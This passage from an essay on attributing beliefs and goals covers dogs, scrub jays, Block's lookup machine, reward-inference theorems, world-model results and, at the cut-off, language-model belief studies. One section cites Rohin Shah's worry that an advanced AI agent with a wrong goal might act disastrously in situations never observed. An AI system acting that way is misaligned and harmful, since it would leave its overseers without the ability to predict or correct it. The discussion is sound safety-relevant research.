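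Her main example was a pair of quiz contestants who are physical duplicates. In English, "jade" covers two kinds of stone, jadeite and nephrite. One contestant speaks English, and the other belongs to a community with a word that sounds the same but covers only jadeite. Neither knows that there are two kinds. Each is shown a piece of nephrite and answers, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the grand prize, and the other wins nothing. Everything inside them is the same until the audience reacts, so only their relations to their communities can explain why one won.

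Baker's contestants differ in what their words mean, which is a separate matter from which object a de re report mentions. But the case supports the more general point that some facts about what people do depend on more than their inner states. Fodor had partly anticipated this in 1980. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Mr Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, she is insulting her future husband. An account of her mental states can explain why she is rude, but nobody should expect it to explain why she insults her future husband. Fodor was betting that behaviour would prove systematic under descriptions the agent would recognise.

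So Fodor and his critics were often explaining different things. The table separates them for three of the cases.

| Case | What the subject's own way of representing things explains | What we can explain only by adding a relation to the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Two quiz contestants | Both say "The stone is jade" | One wins and the other loses |
| Nicole, who takes a cow for a deer | She aims and fires | She shoots a cow |
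| John, who thinks the girl is in Latvia | He asks a travel agent about flights | He travels away from the girl he wants to meet |

The division is less neat when an action takes a long time. Other critics of Fodor have argued that we can sometimes predict where people will go from facts that are not yet in their heads. Suppose a tourist arrives at the station in a strange town and wants to see the cathedral. If the cathedral is to the north, we can expect her to end up walking north, even though she doesn't yet know the way. Her exact double, in a town where the cathedral is to the south, will end up walking south. At each corner, her next step depends on what she sees and how she interprets it. But to predict the whole walk that way, we would need to know every sign she will read and everyone she will ask, so it is much simpler to predict it from the building she wants to reach.

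Here her relation to the building explains the direction of her movements as well as their success, because she can correct her course as she goes. But the prediction assumes something about how she thinks of the building. If she knows it only as the church where her grandparents married, signs to the cathedral won't help her. Fodor was therefore right that her own way of representing things explains each step, but wrong if he thought it best explains every pattern the steps form.

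### The dog and the buried bone

John could tell us whether he thinks of the girl as his neighbour, but a dog couldn't, so dogs are a harder test for Fodor's view. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich 1979) gives the example of Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes outside and paws at the spot. The natural explanation is that he believes there is a bone there and wants to get it. We give a similar explanation of why a thirsty man goes to the refrigerator after seeing his wife put beer in it.

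But it is not clear that Fido believes there is a *bone* there. He knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in a blue whale's collarbone, and he could not tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in suitably flavoured soya. We would not say a person with such a poor grasp of bones had beliefs about them. The same difficulty arises with "meaty", "yard" and "buried". If we can't say what Fido believes, it seems absurd to explain his digging by his beliefs.

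In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), the Australian philosopher David Armstrong suggested that when we say what a dog believes, we are making a de re report. On his view, the dog's belief has a definite content, but we refer to the belief in our own words because we don't yet know how the dog represents things. Armstrong considered de dicto reports more fundamental because they give the content in the believer's mind, and he treated de re reports as substitutes until we know more.

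He spelled this out for a dog that believes its master is at the door. The belief has the form R(*a*, *b*), where:

- *a* is the dog's own concept of an individual, and picks out the same individual as our words "the dog's master".
- *b* is the dog's own concept of a thing, and picks out the same thing as our words "the door".
- R is the dog's own concept of a relation, and applies to the same pairs of things, or nearly the same, as our word "at".

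The dog may think of its master by smell and of the door as the place where people appear. Our report is still true on Armstrong's analysis, because the dog's concepts pick out the right things. He thought animal psychologists might take generations to discover the dog's exact concepts, but that there was something definite to discover.

Stich's first objection was that English has no form of words that works like this. A de re report lets us change how we refer to the object, but not what we say the subject believes about it. Armstrong needs to change both, because he does not think the dog has our concept of being at a door. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class and, by coincidence, the people who are going to audit it are exactly those who have witnessed the birth of a giant panda in captivity. It does not follow, on any reading of the sentence,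 that Jones believes the chairman has witnessed such a birth.

Stich regarded this objection as superficial, because Armstrong could simply invent the form of words he needs. Stich defined it for him and called it "believes*":

- S believes* that R(*a*, *b*) if and only if there are terms *a*′ and *b*′ that refer to the same things as *a* and *b*, and a predicate R′ that applies to the same things as R or nearly so, such that S believes, de dicto, that R′(*a*′, *b*′).

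Under this definition, Armstrong assumes that for any true report of what a dog believes*, there must be a true de dicto report of what it believes. Stich's second and more serious objection was that no amount of research would find such a de dicto report. Suppose that after years of work, psychologists discover that Fido treats as bones exactly those objects with properties P₁ to P*n*, where each property is some complicated fact about shape, texture or organic chemistry. When Fido has one of these objects in front of him and tenses with anticipation, we still can't say that he believes it is a bone. It is even less plausible that he believes it has properties P₁ to P*n*, because only someone with a good knowledge of geometry and chemistry could believe that.

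Stich thought the problem lay in how we attribute content to beliefs. In his view, we can say what someone believes about bones only if she shares many of our own beliefs about them. Fido does not, so studying him more closely will not let us say what he believes about bones.

We expect a belief to interact with desires, perception and other beliefs to produce behaviour, and Fido's inner states may well do this. We also expect a belief to have content that we can express, which Fido's states lack. Without such content, we can't call a belief true or false, or say whether the dog reasons well. But if we require it, whether a creature has beliefs will depend on how much it resembles us, which is not a useful distinction for a science of behaviour. Stich concluded that our concept of belief does not settle whether animals like Fido have beliefs.

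The second objection rules out Armstrong's hope of finding the right English sentence, but it is less of a problem for Fodor. His view requires Fido to have inner representations that affect his behaviour because of their form, whether or not they can be translated. If Stich is right, we may one day explain the digging by describing how Fido's representations work, even though no sentence beginning "Fido believes that" captures them exactly.

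### Approximate reports

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen (2022) argued against Stich that we can have good evidence that an animal has beliefs before we know what it believes, and that we can then describe those beliefs well enough for explanation.

They take a certain kind of flexibility as evidence for belief. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest whenever they detect oleic acid, so if we know that an ant has detected the acid, we can predict what it will do. We can't predict Harry's behaviour this way from his belief that the sun is shining, because he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. His belief is *decoupled* from any particular action, meaning it can combine with different desires and other beliefs to produce different behaviour.

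Learning alone does not show decoupling. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. Plovers can learn that a particular person is harmless, so they are not mere automata. But this learning changes only which creatures set off the display, and a plover that takes something for a predator under these conditions always responds in the same way. Vervet monkeys' representations of eagles, snakes and leopards are also closely tied to particular ways of escaping, although the monkeys can use what they know about social relations in many ways. Starzak and Newen concluded that decoupling comes in degrees, and that an animal's states can be more or less like beliefs.

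They lowered the standard Stich had set for saying what an animal believes. No two people have exactly the same network of beliefs, and a person from New Guinea or ancient Rome may share few of ours, yet we explain what such people do by their beliefs. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we know she has only a vague idea of what an uncle is, but the report still explains why she has started to paint him a picture. In their view, we always understand such reports relative to the abilities of the kind of creature we are talking about.

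They also appealed to what Davy's mother says about him and his strict teacher, but this comparison is less helpful than it looks. Her report is exactly true and leaves out only how Davy picks out his teacher, though it assumes that he shares her concept of being too strict. "Fido believes that there is a bone there" uses a concept that Fido lacks, so as a report of how he sees things, it is only roughly true. The three-year-old is the better comparison, because a report that uses the word "uncle" also attributes more understanding to her than she has.

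A rough report is useful if we know where it will mislead us. For this reason, Starzak and Newen required more than flexible behaviour. The animal's informational states must also have parts that it can recombine, and the animal must be able to sort new information and correct itself. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex could classify one object as red, round and wooden, and apply each label to other objects too. In another of their examples, rats in an eight-arm maze learned that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning meant chocolate in arm 7 at midday. This suggests that the rats separately represent the kind of food, the place and the time of day, whether or not they have our concept of midday.

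### What scrub jays remember about their food

Scrub jays hide food and return for it later. A jay that goes to the right place can be said to remember of some worm that it is under the sand there. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, investigated what a jay remembers about food it has hidden.

The experiment used wax worms, which jays prefer but which decay, and peanuts, which keep. The birds hid both in ice-cube trays filled with sand. Each trial used a new tray with a different arrangement of Lego bricks around it to make it distinctive. In one kind of trial, a jay hid peanuts in one half of the tray while a clear cover closed off the other half. After 120 hours it hid worms in the other half, and 4 hours later it could search the whole tray, while the worms were still fresh. In the other kind of trial, the jay hid the worms first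 and the peanuts second, so the worms had been buried for 124 hours when it searched.

Three groups of birds had different experiences of old worms during training. Birds in the Degrade group found that the worms had decayed. The experimenters secretly replaced the Replenish group's old worms with fresh ones, and took the Pilfer group's old worms away, as a thief might. In the final tests, they removed all the food from every tray and put in fresh sand, so that no bird could see or smell where the food had been. They analysed the results of 17 birds, leaving out six that had not hidden both foods.

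| Group | What the birds had found in place of old worms | Searched the worm side first after 4 hours | Searched the worm side first after 124 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | decayed worms | 80% | 0% |
| Replenish | fresh worms | 100% | 100% |
| Pilfer | nothing | 100% | 71% |

The total number of searches showed a similar pattern. After 124 hours, the Degrade group searched the peanut side more, the Replenish group searched the worm side more, and the Pilfer group showed no significant preference.

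The trays contained only sand in both tests, so the difference in where the Degrade birds searched must have come from what they remembered. In this respect they were like Winograd's program, whose moves depended on its memory and not on any blocks. The Replenish group also rules out the explanation that jays simply forget worms faster than peanuts, because birds in that group still went to the worm side after five days.

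A de re report can't distinguish the two groups. A Degrade bird and a Replenish bird each remembered, of certain worms, that it had hidden them on a certain side, but the Degrade bird avoided that side and the Replenish bird went straight to it. To explain the difference, we have to say that the birds keep track of what kind of food they hid, where and how long ago, and combine this with what they have learned about old worms.

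Memory for how long ago something happened is the most informative of the three. According to *Episodic memory in animals?*, ordinary associative learning can explain memory for what is where, as when a rat learns to press one lever for water and another for food. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards* provides a contrast, because its chimpanzees found food by associating it with locations. It would be true to say that both species know where the food is, but this would hide the difference between them.

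Later experiments make it less likely that the jays were following one fixed rule about worms. *Why might animals remember?* describes jays that learned to search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one, the reverse of the original pattern. When jays found that some food of one kind had decayed at an unexpected rate, they also changed their expectations about other food of that kind. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports a replication of the earlier findings and addresses some alternative explanations.

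Starzak thinks the best explanation is that the jays believe the worms have spoiled, as Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) reports. The 1998 experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because a Degrade bird might represent old worms as spoiled or only as not worth digging up. It might also judge their age from how faint its memory of hiding them has become, without representing a number of days. The experiment shows which differences matter to the jay, but not how the jay represents them.

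### What would replace a de re report

Armstrong wanted to replace our reports about dogs with an exact account of what dogs have in mind. Stich was probably right that no English sentence will ever give such an account. But we can still ask what psychologists would have to learn about Fido to explain his digging without relying on our word "bone".

They would need to know when Fido treats one object in two ways and when he treats two objects alike. They could test whether he still digs up the bone when it has lost its smell, and whether he digs just as eagerly for the plastic one. With enough tests like these, they could draw up Stich's list of properties P₁ to Pₙ. The list would predict some of Fido's mistakes, which "he believes there is a bone there" does not. But they would learn only what sets off his response, not whether he has a representation of the bone that he can use in other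 ways or a fixed routine like the plover's display.

To find that out, they would have to change what he wants or knows. If Fido represents the bone as being in a certain place, he should lose interest when he has just eaten his fill of bones, look for another way round when the gate to the yard is shut, and head for the house when he sees his master dig the bone up and carry it indoors. He should not have to learn each response separately. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* sets a similar requirement for memories like the jays'. The animal must store what happened, where and when in a single representation, and in a way that does not fix how the information will be used.

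The strongest evidence would be a successful prediction about a new combination. The jays came close to providing this when they applied what they had learned about how fast one batch of food decayed to other food of the same kind. For Fido, the psychologists might first establish that he represents the place separately from what is buried there. They could then predict that if he learns to avoid a patch of ground while looking for a ball, he will also stop digging there for bones. If he did, they would have learned something about the parts of his representation that they could not have learned from a list of the objects he digs for.

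An account that passed these tests would explain Fido's behaviour better than any de re report, even if it described his beliefs with diagrams or technical terms instead of English words. The de re report would still be useful, for example to a neighbour who wants to save her flower bed and needs to know that Fido thinks there is a bone in it.

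## How much behaviour alone reveals about mechanism

The tests of how Fido represents his bone all involve changing his situation and watching what he does. They rely on the assumption that enough behaviour will show what kind of mechanism produces it. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described an imaginary machine for which this assumption is false. John McCarthy had mentioned a similar machine in passing in 1956, but Block was the first to work out the argument in detail.

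### A machine that looks up its replies

Block began with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the participants can type only finitely many strings of sentences. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would reply.

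The machine needs only the list and a way to search it. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for the whole hour, whatever the judge types.

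Block thought that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers'. He compared it to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Jones plays brilliantly in both games, but we stop admiring him when we learn how he does it.

The intentional stance predicts the machine's behaviour as well as it predicts Aunt Bertha's. If she believes of her nephew that he is wasting her time, we can expect short answers to questions about him, both from her and from the machine. But the two work quite differently inside. One piece of good news about the nephew could change everything Aunt Bertha says about him. No single part of the machine stores her opinion of him, so the programmers would have to rewrite every string in which he might come up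 to get the same effect.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called *psychologism*. He claimed only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as searching a list, rule intelligence out. On his view, a system can work differently from us and still be intelligent. If we met Martians who wrote good films and journal articles, we would not call them stupid on learning that their minds were unlike ours. Psychologism contradicts the "if" half of Dennett's biconditional, which implies that a system with Aunt Bertha's conversational behaviour has the beliefs we would attribute to her.

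*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that the nature of its linguistic behaviour, rather than of its inner processes, shows this. Block argued that being unable to discuss this morning's news would not show that the machine lacks intelligence, since an intelligent castaway could not discuss it either.

### Peacocke's remotely controlled body

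Block thought the same trick would work for everything a person does. If Martians' eyes passed on a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs, there would be finitely many possible pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each.

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body that has no working brain and whose nerves are linked by radio to a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite list of conditionals specifying how a typical person with a given past would respond to a given stimulus. It uses the list to move the body, which therefore behaves in every situation just as a person would. Peacocke held that the body has no beliefs or desires, although we could interpret its behaviour as easily as anyone's.

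Peacocke's body is a harder case for interpretationists than Stich's puppets. Martians decide what the puppets do, so we can say that the beliefs we attributed to the puppets really belong to the Martians, but nobody decides what Peacocke's body does. An interpretationist could require that a believer's own internal processes produce its behaviour, which would exclude the body as long as the computer stays on Mars. But if engineers moved the computer into the skull, the body would meet the requirement, even though the list would work as before. To exclude the body in that case, the interpretationist has to say what kind of internal process a believer needs.

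### The size of the table

Dennett replied that such machines are not real possibilities. We can check this by working out how long the list would be. Suppose a conversation has 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible strings is 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

This figure is too high, because most of those strings are nonsense. Block roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also pointed out that the programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so that the list branches only when the judge types, and by restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. The table shows the effect of these savings for both lengths of conversation,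 assuming that the judge types half the words.

| Conversation | What the machine stores | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words, vocabulary of 10,000 | every string of words | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| 100 words, vocabulary of 10,000 | one reply to anything the judge might type | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 100 words, vocabulary of 850 | one reply to anything the judge might type | about 3 × 10¹⁴⁶ |
| 100 words, as five meaningful sentences | every string of meaningful sentences | 10⁷⁵ |
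| An hour, as 100 meaningful sentences | every string of meaningful sentences | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| An hour, as 100 meaningful sentences | one reply to any meaningful sentence from the judge | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The smallest of these lists, for a conversation of five sentences, would still need far more entries than there are atoms in the Earth.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build the machine

Dennett raised this problem in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference. Block reports that Dennett was willing to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, provided that the system avoids a *combinatorial explosion*, in which each extra step multiplies the work or storage required. Block's machine fails this condition, although people somehow meet it.

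Block answered that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, the list might fit into a space the size of a head. He also pointed out that Dennett's proviso is a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism.

Block doubted that the proviso would exclude every unintelligent machine anyway. A computer might store the position and velocity of every particle in your body, calculate how they will move when light from a screen reaches your eyes, and type whatever your fingers would have typed. It would solve the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation would not need a bigger machine. Block thought such a computer would not be thinking your thoughts, though he admitted he had not fully argued for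 this. Many people would disagree with him, since the calculation at least tracks everything that goes on in your brain. The list of conversations is a much clearer case of a machine without intelligence.

Block is right about the biconditional. If a system must avoid a combinatorial explosion to count as a believer, then whether it is one depends partly on its innards, contrary to Dennett's claim that it is a believer "whatever its innards". But Dennett is right that we can infer something about a real system's innards from its behaviour. Anything of ordinary size that talks sensibly for an hour cannot be searching a list of whole conversations. It must construct its replies from a store of information that is tiny compared with the number of possible conversations, so it must reuse parts of that store across many replies.

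So we can infer something about the mechanism from behaviour and some elementary physics, but not what its reusable parts are or whether any of them corresponds to a word in our attributions. Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally could both be small enough to build, and they would behave like Mary while computing their behaviour differently.

### A rational mouse and an anti-rational mouse

In Block's example we know what to attribute to the machine and ask what is inside it. But behaviour may not even settle which goals to attribute. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for a simple model in which a system's behaviour results from two things:

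- a *reward function* R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the system wants it
- a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the system's rationality, irrationality and biases

Suppose a system has a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The system's behaviour, or *policy*, is then π = p(R). An observer who knows π completely still has to work out p and R. Any reward function is compatible with π, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. So unless the observer assumes something about the planner, the behaviour is no evidence about the goals.

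We can see the problem in the mouse that goes right, towards the cheese and away from the cat. We naturally say that it wants the cheese and chooses sensibly. But we could reverse both halves of this explanation:

| Explanation | Value of going left, to the cat | Value of going right, to the cheese | How the planner chooses | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner with reward R | −1 | +1 | takes the highest value | goes right |
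| Anti-rational planner with reward −R | +1 | −1 | takes the lowest value | goes right |

On the reversed explanation, the mouse longs to meet the cat and always does whatever is worst for achieving this. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can reverse any explanation in this way, including one that credits the system with ordinary human failings. They defined the negative of a planner by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that:

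(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The two explanations therefore agree about every situation, and watching the mouse in more mazes will not help us choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By this measure, the reversed explanation is hardly more complicated than the original, because putting a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward adds very little to the program. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. In one, the system wants nothing and just follows π. In another, it wants to perform exactly the actions it performs, each for its own sake.

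A believable account of a human being is probably longer than these explanations. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. To explain their offers, we would have to say how much of each reflected what the person wanted and how much was due to the irrelevant number. The policy alone does not contain this division. Armstrong and Mindermann argued informally that the believable account is longer, but did not prove it. Their whole result also assumes that programs are written in a reasonable language, because in a strange enough language any explanation could be the shortest.

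People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we must share what they called *normative assumptions*, which we do not learn from observing behaviour. Dennett's instruction to treat a system as rational is one such assumption. He could reasonably reply that it is part of the meaning of "want" that creatures tend to get what they want when they can, so the anti-rational mouse is only a misleading description of an ordinary one. But then the rationality assumption helps determine which desires the mouse has, so we cannot first learn its desires and then discover that it is rational.

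We might not learn what the mouse wants by examining its brain either. Suppose we found that its brain assigns a number to each option and picks the option with the highest number. We could then rule out the explanation that the mouse wants nothing. But the number could represent how good the mouse thinks the option is, or how bad, in which case it picks the option it thinks is worst. We couldn't tell which from the mechanism alone, so we would still need the normative assumption.

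### Formal versions of the intentional stance

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the system's true surroundings, and they do not consider what the system believes about those surroundings. If we can choose which beliefs to attribute as well as which goals, even more attributions will fit the behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) studies attributions of both kinds for a system that receives inputs and produces outputs in discrete steps. The proofs are in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

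One formal account represents a system's beliefs and goal together as an imaginary environment that sends the system inputs and sometimes registers a success, which the system may not be able to detect. We may attribute this environment to the system if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of at least one success in it. The environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents what the system believes about them.

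McGregor and colleagues proved that, for any deterministic behaviour, there is an environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In the constructed environment, a single departure from the behaviour makes success permanently impossible. This generalises Dennett's joke about a lectern that never moves, which is exactly how it should behave if it believes that moving would ruin everything.

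They called the result a kind of "no-go theorem": every deterministic system behaves as some ideally rational agent would, so no special feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from other systems. They also noted that their theory does not yet explain why some attributions are more useful than others, which is what Dennett cared about. Dennett's compression test would exclude the attribution to the lectern, but the theory does not include that test.

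McGregor and colleagues' theory also does not account for modes of presentation. In their example, someone believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but does not believe that the number of biscuits squared is 49. The theory treats these as the same belief because they are true in exactly the same environments. McGregor and colleagues suspected that a theory that distinguished them would need some account of how a system processes information, since this affects the system's delays and errors.

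The theory limits how attributed beliefs may change over time. If an attribution fits a system now, a suitably updated version will still fit after the next input. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, except that the system must also reason as though it has not yet succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded, in which case doing A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it has failed, in which case only B will work. It should do B, because it needs only one success.

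Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor looked inside the system instead. In 2021 they proposed a way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs. An interpretation assigns each state a set of probabilities about something outside the machine. It is consistent if the probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another.

A simple counter goes up by one whenever a coin lands heads and down by one whenever it lands tails. Suppose the coin lands on one side two times in three, but we don't know which. By Bayes' rule, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. We can therefore interpret a count of *m* as the belief that the odds are 2ᵐ to 1 that the coin favours heads. A device that remembers only the last toss can't be interpreted this way, because a second head in a row would leave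 its state unchanged when the odds should have doubled.

But we could also interpret the counter as dealing with a coin that lands on its favoured side three times in four. Each head then triples the odds, and a count of *m* means odds of 3ᵐ to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing inside the counter supports one over the other. Knowing the mechanism rules out some attributions but still leaves more than one.

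Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extended this approach to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must choose actions without seeing the full state of the world. In their account, we can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the world and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. The beliefs may be false, as long as the machine updates them correctly. Biehl and Virgo assumed that we know the machine's internal workings, which they admitted is a strong assumption, so someone who has only observed the machine's behaviour cannot apply their test.

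### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

A more recent theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, we can reconstruct a model of its surroundings from its choices alone. The model is an estimate of how likely each outcome is for each action in each situation.

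The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change.
- The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from and does not choose at random.
- We can give the agent any goal that consists of up to *n* subgoals in a fixed order, or of a choice between several such sequences. They called *n* the *depth* of the goal.
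- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. So δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain outcome, and let P̂ be the estimate we recover. Then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals of depth 50 and about 0.02 for goals of depth 1,000. So the choices of an agent that can carry out longer plans must reflect the probabilities more accurately. We can get an accurate model even from an agent that often fails, if its goals are deep enough. The estimate may still be poor for very rare outcomes, because a small error is large relative to a tiny probability.

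We can recover a probability by offering the agent a series of either-or goals and seeing when its choice changes. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30% of the time, and we want to learn this figure without watching the door. We tell the robot to press the button ten times and to bring about one of two results: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot must start by turning left if it chooses "at most" and right if it chooses "more than", so we only need to watch its first turn.

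| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | What a perfect robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | more than 0 |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most 4 |

The robot switches when *r* reaches 3, so we estimate that the door opens 3 times in 10. A less reliable robot may switch a little too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, for example, it may choose an option that is half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could first choose "at most" when *r* is 2, 3 or 4. With more presses, we could locate the switching point more precisely.

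The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at goals for its next step, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

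Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the conditions. His version covers agents that choose partly at random and cannot always see which state they are in, provided δ is less than one half. He also showed that, for agents that do not choose at random, goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough.

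### Why the recovered model is not yet an internal representation

A robot could pass this test without working out any probabilities. Its makers might have stored a table listing the right first turn for every goal we could give it. The method would still recover the figure of 30%, because it uses only the policy, and the table produces the same policy as a robot that plans. Whoever or whatever filled in the table must have known about the door, just as Block's programmers had to know how Aunt Bertha talks, but no part of the robot represents how often the door opens.

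Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. An internal representation, in the sense used here, must be a state that the system uses to produce its behaviour, and the theorem does not identify any such state.

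In Cifuentes's version, an agent that cannot tell any of the states of its environment apart can still do as well as possible on the goals in his proof. It can wander at random until it has pressed the button often enough, because there is no penalty for taking a long time, and it may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Only its first choice, when it picks the more likely of two results, depends on the world. That choice has to reflect the probability, but the agent never needs to recognise the door when it reaches it.

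The recovered model is also in our terms, because we decide what counts as a state when we set the goals. We get back a probability that "the door" opens, and the estimate would be the same even if the robot registered the door only as a change in the light. The model is like a de re report in this way, since such a report identifies an object in the attributor's words and omits the mode of presentation. Richens and colleagues considered a variant in which the agent acts well according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The method then recovers the agent's own model, but we have to assume from the start that the agent has one.

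This theorem does not contradict the results about goals. Each shows what follows from some given facts about the system.

| Result | What we are given | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | behaviour and the real environment | nothing about the goals, until we assume something about the planner |
| McGregor and colleagues | behaviour | for any deterministic behaviour, at least one combination of beliefs and a goal makes it uniquely best |
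| Biehl and Virgo | the internal workings | which beliefs and goals fit the internal states, often more than one set |
| Richens and colleagues | behaviour, goals and a minimum level of competence | approximate probabilities for the real environment |

We know the robot's goals because we give them to it and can check whether it achieves them. No one gives the mouse its goals, but if we assume that it wants cheese and is good at getting it, we may learn from its choices what information about the maze it must have. In assuming this, however, we have already adopted the intentional stance, so the result is not independent evidence that the stance is correct.

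### Prediction in new circumstances

All these results assume that we know what the system would do in every situation, or at least that we can ask it about any goal. In practice we see a small part of its behaviour and want to predict the rest. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that the intentional stance falls short here. He accepts it as an account of what people mean when they call something an agent. His concern is with arguments that an advanced AI system might do something disastrous that it has never done before, because it is an agent with the wrong goal.

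If calling a system an agent means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, we have evidence of its agency only from the situations we have observed, none of which was a disaster. Shah asks why we should expect the predictions to stay reliable in a very different situation. Answering "because it is an agent" would only repeat that they are reliable. He thinks we need some other reason, such as how the system works, trends across similar systems, or what kinds of solution its training tends to produce.

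For an hour, we could predict the replies of Block's machine by attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, and we would have good reason to trust the method. Then the machine would run out of stored strings and stop. Someone who knew about the list of strings could have predicted this, but nothing in the successful predictions suggested it.

A defender of the intentional stance can answer that a good attribution has to work in new situations as well as old ones. Being an agent would still mean being predictable in terms of beliefs and desires, but over a wider range of circumstances. This preserves the definition but concedes Shah's practical point, because we can't check the wider range in advance. Our confidence must therefore rest on something besides the behaviour we have observed. We rarely notice this with people and animals because we have good reason to think that a person or animal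 we have just met works much like others we know, but we have less reason to assume this of a machine.

The best way to decide the matter for a particular system is to change something inside it and see how much of its behaviour changes. Suppose we find a state in the robot that seems to represent how often the door opens, and we change it to correspond to 60%. If the robot uses this state as a representation of the door, it should switch its choice when *r* reaches 6 instead of 3. It should also be more likely to rely on the door in tasks that don't involve counting, such as getting out of the room quickly. In a robot that looks up its first turn in a table, changing one entry would change its response to only one goal.

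## What tests of behaviour and of internal states have found in language models

Researchers can run the kind of experiment imagined for the robot with the door on a real neural network, because they can read every number the network computes and change any of them partway through the calculation. Much of this work concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. Researchers can ask a language model about one case in many ways, starting afresh each time so that no answer influences the next. This lets them measure how well an attribution of belief predicts what the model will do, and then look for an internal state that matches the attribution.

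### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied behaviour alone. They asked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, would predict its other answers about that case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- A patient from a US health survey. Does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
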